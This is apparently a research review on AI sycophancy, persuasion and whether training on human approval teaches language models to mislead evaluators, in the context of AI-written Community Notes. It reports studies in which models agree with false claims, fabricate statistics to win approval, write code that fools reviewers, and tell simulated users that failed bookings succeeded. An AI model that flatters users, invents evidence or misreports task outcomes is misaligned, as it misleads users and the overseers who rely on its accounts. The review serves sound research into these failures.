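The regression on HH-RLHF counted all agreement alike, though agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with right and wrong users by having a language model grade how valid each user's claim was and how far each reply endorsed it. They did this for HH-RLHF and two newer datasets: Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on competing chatbots' answers, and Community Alignment, which records the choices of annotators in five countries.

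| Dataset | Preferred reply was more agreeable, minus less agreeable | Only the preferred reply agreed inappropriately, minus only the other one |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +2.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +0.1 points |

People favoured agreeable replies, but often where agreement was appropriate, and the harmful part of this preference was limited to certain cases. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, the preference for agreeable replies reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. But Chatbot Arena voters slightly favoured the less agreeable reply when users with an invalid claim seemed open to disagreement.

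Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so their stronger bias fits the conjecture about people who rate replies addressed to them. But the datasets differ in many other ways, including their topics and instructions. The automated graders agreed only moderately with one another about which replies were inappropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, so their study does not show how much optimisation would magnify the small gaps.

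They did run a training experiment with an AI judge in place of human raters. Claude wrote grading instructions for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and the judge used them to grade a small Llama model during training. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the instructions emphasised a value and in 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 random values produced changes in both directions.

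One set of instructions rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked Claude for sycophancy. A developer could accidentally introduce a similar bias by having a model grade draft notes on whether they would offend either political camp.

Human preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. In one test, they challenged correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals and measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

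| Model | After pretraining | After imitating example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training lowered the rate in two models and raised it slightly in the third. Across this test and two others, on opinions and personal advice, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest increases, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came when OLMo was trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

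These results do not entirely rule out human ratings as a cause of sycophancy. In the preference data for all three models, preferred replies scored higher than rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. Many of the example answers also came from larger models that had themselves undergone preference training, so ratings may have had an indirect influence. But Yang and colleagues show that a model's sycophancy is poor evidence of how ratings changed it, so AI note writers also need to be compared before and after training on ratings.

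### How sycophantic current models are

Rates from different studies are hard to compare, so comparisons within a single study are safer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used sycophancy test, reports that phrasing a user's claim as a question can change the result substantially, and that researchers often rely on automated graders that nobody has checked against human judgement.

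Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same 3,298 invented messages, each containing a false, disputed or unverifiable claim. They recorded how often the models agreed when they should have corrected or qualified the claim. The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | User closed to disagreement | User open to disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.1% | 0.3% |
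| GPT-5.2 | 12.3% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 19.7% |
| Grok-4 | 65.9% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9% | 36.3% |

Companies have since released newer models, and messages designed to provoke agreement will produce higher rates than everyday use. Still, the rates differed widely between models, so capable models evidently don't have to be sycophantic. A developer's choice of model could matter more than the few points that preference training added in the study of open models. Placing a short profile of the user before the message increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average.

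Instructions also make a large difference to how often a model gives in to a user. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated several of the 2023 tests on GPT-5.4-mini. After a single "Are you sure?", the model wrongly changed its answer in 4.2% of cases when its instructions put accuracy first, and in 15.4% when they told it to flatter the user. Repeated pressure had a much larger effect. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer to TruthfulQA questions, the model's final accuracy was 59.6% with no special instructions, 81.9% with the accuracy-first instructions and 8.7% with the flattering ones. On a separate knowledge test without pressure, the model did about equally well in all three conditions.

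Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the versions. Participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most flattering one 4.47. They also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the one without special instructions (3.73 versus 4.26). Extra flattery brought no significant gain over that default version, which was already fairly sycophantic.

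The researchers measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so participants were not knowingly choosing errors. They may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its disagreement, but the experiment cannot separate the two. The distinction matters for fact checks because, if bluntness lowers an accurate note's ratings, a developer can soften the wording and keep the facts, whereas if raters dislike the correction itself, only changing what the note says will please them.

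## How persuasive are models when they argue for something false?

The third study that Li and colleagues cite measures how often a model can talk people into a wrong answer when researchers tell it to. The paper has since changed its title and order of authors. The current version, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), reports two experiments.

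### A quiz with paid persuaders

The researchers preregistered the first experiment, committing to their main analyses in advance. Of its 1,242 participants, 888 took a quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. The quiz had ten two-choice questions, a mixture of trivia, trick questions and short-term forecasts. A fifth of the quiz-takers worked alone. The others discussed each question in a live chat with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz-takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading quiz-takers.

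Quiz-takers chose the answer they were being persuaded to pick 67.5% of the time when Claude was the persuader and 59.9% of the time when a human was. The gap was wider when the answer was wrong.

| Persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a human | Accuracy with Claude | Accuracy with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 55.1% | 62.4% |

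The 45.7% figure overstates how many people Claude misled, because people working alone also got about 30% of their answers wrong. Claude's false arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 points from the 70.2% that people achieved alone, and its true arguments raised it by 12.2 points. Liu and colleagues point out that this baseline left less room for accuracy to rise than to fall. Relative to that room, the true arguments had the larger effect, reducing errors by about 41%, while the false ones reduced correct answers by about 22%.

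Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz-takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader had no such effect. Contributors to Community Notes, who can see which notes are AI-generated, might become wary in the same way, though that could also reduce support for accurate AI notes.

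The follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3 instead of Claude and replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories. DeepSeek's false arguments reduced quiz-takers' accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%. On the types of question that both experiments used, quiz-takers chose the wrong answer DeepSeek argued for 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for human persuaders. DeepSeek had no significant advantage over humans when it argued for right answers. The human figures come from the first experiment, so this comparison was not randomised.

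Liu and colleagues then looked for features of the chats that might explain Claude's advantage. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while people wrote about 14. Claude also used more "maximizers", words of complete conviction such as "absolutely" and "definitely". When the researchers analysed five features together, only maximizers explained a significant part of Claude's lead, about 1.4 points out of 7.9. DeepSeek used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive, so confident wording is at most part of the explanation.

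The experiment does not test whether optimisation makes a model deceptive. The researchers told Claude that it was playing a consensual game, that lying was "part of the fun" and that it must never reveal which side it was on. Claude had not been trained on quiz-takers' approval, and the researchers did not test what it would do if asked for an accurate answer. The quiz-takers were not allowed to look anything up, like the crowd-workers in the sycophancy study, but they had money at stake, unlike Community Notes contributors.

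### Selecting replies that change minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, came closer to testing the effect of optimisation, because they selected a model's replies using a score that ignored accuracy. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a task, which for most was a conversation with a language model. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue for, but told it to make things up in only one condition.

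GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained models for persuasion in two ways. One was to train open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other was to use 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would shift the participant's opinion. The persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted shift, a method called best-of-N selection.

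Training for persuasion increased a model's persuasive effect by up to 51%. Selecting among candidate replies raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across the small and large Llama models, selection added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Imitation raised accuracy by 4.9 points without a significant gain in persuasion, perhaps because some of the imitated conversations came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. In commercial models, selection added only about 0.6 points of persuasion, possibly because the candidate replies were too similar for it to make much difference.

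The researchers also randomly assigned each model one of eight prompts. Some suggested a technique, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values, while a basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The most persuasive prompt asked for facts and evidence, and it moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. With this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other prompts, but a smaller share of them were accurate. GPT-4.5 also became less accurate with this prompt.

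| Model | Accurate claims with the facts-and-evidence prompt | Accurate claims with other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Across all models and prompts, 81% of claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be the most persuasive. These contained about 22 claims each, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A participant in one of these 500 conversations therefore read six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

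The largest fall in accuracy between two versions of one model came from OpenAI's own training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published enough about what changed between the two versions to show whether training on human approval caused the fall.

### Do the false claims do the persuading?

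In the press release *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) call the pattern a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. This could mean that falsehoods persuade better than facts, or that models make more mistakes when they produce more claims.

The evidence favours the second explanation. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the total number of claims constant, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. In one condition they told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, and its persuasiveness did not significantly change. But this was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

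Newer models show a similar pattern. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people, including elite competitive debaters. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The number of claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The models used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, so confident wording did not explain their advantage.

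Participants in the 2026 experiments were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Inaccuracy is probably a by-product, but that is only partly reassuring. Even when the score does not reward falsehood, selection can spread false claims if the score rewards something that brings errors with it, such as a large number of claims, and readers overlook the errors. In the earlier model, this corresponds to a negative correlation between accuracy and polish.

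However, using many facts is not always the most persuasive approach. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports the largest effect for GPT-5 with a plain prompt. Across models, plain prompts led to more appeals to moral values and fewer explicit sources and numbers than prompts that asked for information.

### Arguing for and against the same claim

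Most political opinions are neither true nor false, so experiments on them cannot show whether the truth is easier to argue for. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with conspiracy theories in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. An automated fact check classified 91% of the theories as false.

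The model was not clearly more persuasive when it argued for the truth. When allowed to lie, the standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 if it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 points if it argued against one. The last of the four experiments used newer models, which were also allowed to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief | False claims |
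|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, contrary to its instructions. Of the other three models, the one with the fewest false claims raised belief the most. This result fits the view that persuasion does not come from false claims, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

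Costello and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when arguing for a theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory instead. Its effect when arguing against one stayed about the same, at 11.0. A developer could easily give a note writer the same instruction.

That approach has limits, because only 5.9% of the claims behind the remaining 4.6 points were clearly false. GPT-4o could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which researchers call paltering. Comparing each sentence of a note with its source would not catch this.

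The participants' ratings of the models are the closest thing in these experiments to an approval score, and they conflict. In the first two experiments, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. In the first, arguments supporting the theories scored 4.11 out of 5 for strength, and arguments opposing them scored 3.84. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the model had followed its instructions, people rated the model that argued against the theory higher overall, by 0.23 standard deviations. Selecting on such ratings could therefore favour either side, depending on the model and its instructions.

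People were more cautious about what they would say in public. After a model argued against a theory, the proportion of participants who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for a theory, that proportion rose by 4 to 9 points, which was not statistically significant. Contributors may be similarly cautious when they rate notes, although a rating is less public than a post.

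People do not necessarily learn from experience to spot an unreliable model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a series of reasoning questions with a model. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the model that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%. Contributors to Community Notes can see a note's eventual status, but the status reflects other raters' opinions, so a misleading note that fooled most raters would appear to have been a good one.

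### From conversations to short notes

A Community Note is limited to 280 characters, or about 45 words, and it cannot respond to a sceptical reader. A written message can still persuade without a conversation. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some participants only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, so the message alone had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

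Even 200 words can hold more claims than a note. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some models to messages of about 55 words, sent at the speed of a human typist. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models were then no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them. These conversations lasted about six turns, so each message contained about two claims. A note can hold about as many, so an AI note writer has little room to win approval by including many doubtful claims.

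*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared charity appeals written as social media posts, and GPT-4.5's appeals outperformed those by human writers. The study did not compare true appeals with false ones.

An older experiment comes closest to the format of a note. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, showed 1,192 people headlines or trivia statements, each followed by an AI system's verdict of true or false. Half of the participants also saw a short reason written by GPT-3. Wrong verdicts raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and misleading reasons added 0.32. Misleading reasons raised belief in false headlines less when they did not logically support the verdict.

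Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. They did not preregister this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect what people believed beforehand. An honest explanation often confirms a belief that is already roughly right, which leaves less to change.

To be displayed, a misleading note has to convince a far larger share of people than Claude did in the quiz. Under the assumptions of the earlier flooded-airport example, about 78% of raters in each camp must rate a note Helpful if it has 20 ratings, and about 64% if it has 100. A false note that persuaded only 46% of raters, Claude's average across the quiz questions, would stay hidden. A few unusually convincing false notes could still pass.

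Once X displays a note, everyone who sees the post can read it, so a note has an advantage over a chatbot that has to wait for the right topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot quietly argue about universal basic income whenever a user's questions allowed it. The subject never came up in 40% of cases, and opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

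Ratings of real notes show little general preference for persuasive language. In *Truth with a Twist*, Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva (2026) used a classifier to look for 23 persuasion techniques in two million Community Notes. The number of techniques in a note had almost no correlation with its average rating (0.039). Some individual techniques were more strongly associated with ratings. A randomly chosen note with a slippery-slope argument has a higher rating than a randomly chosen note without one about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. For appeals to patriotism, the figure is 43%. Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva did not check whether the notes were accurate, and they used simple average ratings, which include the partisan approval that the bridging algorithm filters out.

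## Does RLHF teach models to mislead their evaluators?

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the model which side to argue for. Helpfulness hacking would have to arise without that instruction, in a model that developers want to be accurate but train on approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment on whether this happens, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They report that RLHF made wrong answers much more convincing to people while barely changing how many answers were right. A later examination of their code found that, on one of their two tasks, the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly.

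The experiment was meant to separate intended from unintended misleading behaviour. The behaviour is intended if researchers deliberately cause it, for example by instructing a model to deceive people or rewarding it for doing so. It is unintended if it is a side effect of training meant to improve the model, as helpfulness hacking would be.

### How the experiment worked

Wen and colleagues measured each answer in three ways:

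- True correctness: whether the answer matches the answer key, or whether a program passes all of a benchmark's tests.
- Human judgement: whether a person who evaluates the answer considers it correct.
- The training reward: the score that training maximises, as a cheap substitute for the other two.

RLHF goes wrong in the way they feared if the training reward and human judgement both rise while true correctness does not.

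The experiments used two tasks and models with 7 billion parameters. On the question task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Separate training runs used two different reward models. One was specific to the task, and the other had learned general preferences from 38,716 comparisons of chatbot answers. On the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the training reward depended on whether the program passed the problem's two easiest tests.

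People then evaluated answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the question task, the researchers hired 45 teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a trial. These evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten experienced Python programmers, mostly students, had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Everyone could answer "correct" or "wrong" with 100% or 75% confidence, or choose "unsure".

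| Training reward | Change in human approval | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Evaluators who made more errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +9.4 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, general reward model | +6.0 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

True correctness hardly changed. On the question task it stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. With half the answers wrong, a rise of 24 points in the false positive rate alone would raise approval by about 12 points. Approval rose by less, which suggests that evaluators also approved correct answers somewhat less often. Their approval therefore became a weaker sign that an answer was correct.

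Lack of effort does not explain the evaluators' errors. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The programming result is statistically weaker than the question-answering results. It depends on only ten people, and its p-value of 0.049 is just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, compared with 0.003 for both question-answering runs.

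### What made the wrong answers convincing

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but what it invented before training was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained model supported a wrong answer about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals with made-up statistics, and the evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. It also picked real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments were less often self-contradictory, and their logical errors were harder to spot. The original model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed.

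The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. Evaluators could no longer find mistakes by reading it, so they relied on a few tests they wrote themselves. In one case, one of its incorrect programs passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem was also incorrect but passed 58.3%, and its clear layout made the error easy to find.

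Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded true correctness. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than under the ordinary training rewards. On the question task, the explanations stayed unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The control suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

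But errors can become harder to spot even when a model is rewarded for correctness rather than for pleasing people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

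In the programming experiment, the training reward came from automatic tests, not from human ratings or a model of them, so it was not an approval score. The result shows what can happen when a developer trains a model on a weak automatic check and then asks people to judge the output.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect unintended deception as well as the intended kind. The probe could identify wrong programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. One possible explanation is that the RLHF-trained model had no internal record that its programs were wrong.

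### What the re-examination found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may account for much of the effect. They first published the critique in December 2025, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it for its 2026 blog track.

They had originally wanted to build on the experiment. Using the published code, they reproduced the training result for the question task with the general reward model, with training reward rising and true correctness falling slightly. But their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published model already chose B in 88.5% of cases before reinforcement learning. These results led them to inspect the code, where they found four problems.

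| Problem | Results affected |
|---|---|
| The reward model never saw the passage | Both question runs |
| The model writing the answers saw only the start of the passage | Both question runs |
| The model writing the programs saw only the start of some problem descriptions | Programming |
| Programs could be no longer than 384 tokens (short pieces of text) | Programming |

Because of the first problem, the reward model could not determine whether an argument was true to the passage, so it could reward only what sounded right. The task-specific reward model had the same limitation during training, so it could not learn what a correct argument looks like.

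The second problem was that the code cut the passage to a few hundred tokens, although the model could have handled 4,096. This left the writer almost as badly informed as the first problem did. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages. It judged that the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question in 88.6% of training examples and 86.4% of validation examples. GPT-4o seems to have been a competent judge, as it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when given the full passage.

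Together, these problems removed most of the reward for accuracy. The writer rarely had enough information to find the right answer, so it could raise its reward only by improving its argument. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could not penalise invented evidence. In the earlier model of accuracy and polish, accuracy was almost fixed, so nearly all the optimisation went into polish.

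The programming task suffered less. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and the limit on length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues did not test either explanation and would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect.

### The corrected rerun and its limits

For the rerun, Chandna and colleagues gave both the writer and the reward model the full passage. Llama 2 could not take in such long texts, so they used a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They also had the writer reason before choosing an answer, whereas in the original study it chose first and then justified its choice. They gave the reward model clearer instructions, including a warning not to trust quotations that do not match the passage.

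True correctness then rose from 49% to 72%. The training reward also rose, so optimising it now made the model better at the task.

A further run kept the new model and instructions but hid most of the passage again. Correctness stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. But correctness no longer fell as it had originally. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute the original failure "entirely" to the missing text, which this run does not support. The new model and instructions were enough to stop the decline, although they did not test which of the two changes mattered.

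They also acknowledge that they had no human evaluators and reran only one of the three set-ups, leaving out the programming task and the task-specific reward model, because each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days. They accept the general claim that optimising on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF leads models to act on that incentive.

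Without human evaluators, the most important measurement is still missing. Wen and colleagues' main finding was about how often people accept wrong answers, and that rate can rise even if a model gives fewer wrong answers, because each one may be more convincing. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model must exploit the reward model before it can fool people. But they tested for exploitation by checking whether true correctness fell, and a reward that favours both accuracy and polish can increase both.

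Even so, the gain in accuracy could mean that readers met slightly fewer convincing errors, even if each error was much harder to detect. Suppose the false positive rate in the corrected set-up had risen from 41% to 65%, as it did in the original experiment. Before training, 51% of answers were wrong and evaluators would have accepted 41% of those, so 21% of all answers would have been wrong but accepted. After training, 28% of answers were wrong and evaluators would have accepted 65% of those, or 18% of all answers.

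### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long document either, so a reward model without the passage simulates realistic, flawed supervision. They also pointed out that they never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. As for the shortened passages, they said that widely used training software commonly cuts text to fit, and that smaller companies may lack the computing power for long texts.

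The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the writer. Raters often judge text without reading its source, so a reward model trained on their ratings could also fail to take the source into account. But limited supervision is no reason to hide the passage from the writer, and a developer who noticed that the writer could not see it would normally fix this.

The two sides also disagree about what the experiment was meant to represent. The paper described its set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline, whereas the reply calls it a "model organism", a model that researchers build to study a particular fault. A model organism can show that a fault is possible and what it looks like, but not how common it is in normal training. The paper did not mention the missing passages, so its readers had no reason to interpret the result so narrowly.

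### Evidence from other experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the human evaluation with the code corrected. The nearest independent test on the same set of questions is *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade a judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that saw only the quotations the Llama model selected. The Llama model could read the whole story, unlike the writer in the disputed experiment. They had it argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

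Training raised how often the judge agreed with the writer from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. Half the assigned answers were wrong, so agreement with wrong answers must have risen about as much as agreement with right ones. The trained writer also used 70% fewer quotations, though this figure varied so much that it was barely significant. It repeated nearly all of its quotations in its second speech.

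This shows that optimising for persuasion can make false arguments more successful even when the writer has all the facts. But misleading was part of the writer's task, since it could not switch to the right answer. Its success with this judge was also only loosely correlated (0.51) with its success with another model, GPT-4o. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the writer had learned tricks that worked on this judge, which might not work on people.

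*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of a model's responses that received the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test called Marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead). These results do not show how many people the model misled.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found much less harm from a weak check. Zhang trained small programming models in two ways that differed only in the tests that determined the reward. One version used about three tests per problem, similar to the programming task above, and the other used about a hundred. The weaker tests regularly rewarded programs that failed the stricter ones. In the main experiment, close to half of those programs had real bugs, and most of the rest failed only because of faults in the stricter tests.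 Yet on new problems, the main model did only 0.2 percentage points worse after training on the weaker tests than after training on the stricter ones.

The number of wrong programs that passed the weak tests did not grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the models probably kept making those mistakes, which the tests missed, rather than learning to exploit the tests. However, the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for just 400 steps. No people judged the programs, so the experiment cannot show whether the code became harder to check.

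### How closely the evaluators resemble note raters

The original experiment still shows that when neither the writer nor the reward model can tell what is true, training can make wrong answers more convincing, even to people who have three minutes and access to the source. The re-examination gives no reason to doubt the human judgements. But the experiment no longer supports the broader claim that RLHF has this effect when the writer and the reward model have the information they need, and the corrected rerun is evidence against it.

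One of those two conditions already exists on X, where ClaimOpinion scores drafts without checking their sources. The other is less common, because an AI note writer can usually look for evidence. It is most likely in the first hours of a news event, when reliable sources do not yet exist. A writer trained to produce approved notes might then learn to write a confident note when the accurate response would be to write nothing.

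The evaluators resemble contributors who open a note's link and skim the page. They are probably more careful than contributors who never open the link, since the researchers paid them, gave them the passage and removed people who blindly agreed with the model. But contributors have no time limit and can choose which notes to rate. The question task also used long passages, which are harder to check than many news reports.

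The biggest difference is that Community Notes combines many judgements. In the flooded-airport example, a note needed 64% to 78% approval, with the lower figure applying to notes with 100 ratings. The false positive rates on the question task were 41% and 47% before training, well short of that range. After training they were 65% and 70%, which would just pass the 64% threshold.

This comparison is rough because calling an answer correct differs from rating a note Helpful, and because the rates are averages over many answers. A few wrong answers may have fooled almost everyone while others fooled hardly anyone. Adding raters would reliably stop errors that fool few people, but it would do little against an error that most people miss for the same reason, such as an invented statistic that nobody looks up.

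## What happens when models are trained on the approval of simulated users and audiences?

In the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model usually lacked the text it needed to answer correctly. Other researchers have trained models on approval while giving them the relevant facts, such as a full news article or an error message that the user cannot see. Most used language models to simulate the users, because training takes thousands of ratings and some of the resulting advice is too dangerous to try on people. The results therefore depend partly on how well the simulated users represent real ones.

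### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. They built four settings:

- Therapy talk: the user describes a temptation, such as gambling or drug use, and likes replies that support it.
- Booking help: the user wants a flight or a table, but the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure and dislikes hearing about it.
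- Advice on actions: the user is unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying cigarettes. Users who go ahead have a good experience and give higher ratings afterwards.
- Political questions: the user's question reveals an opinion, and the user likes agreement.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 128,000 opening situations. Llama 3 8B played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10 in three of the settings, and GPT-4o-mini did this in the fourth. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as "thumbs up" and the lowest-rated sixteenth as "thumbs down". They then trained the chatbot, also a Llama 3 8B model, with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely. They repeated the cycle with new conversations from the updated chatbot until the ratings levelled off.

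The chatbot behaved well in nearly all cases before training. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and theft, telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the risks of harmful actions and agreeing with extreme political views. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in similar ways.

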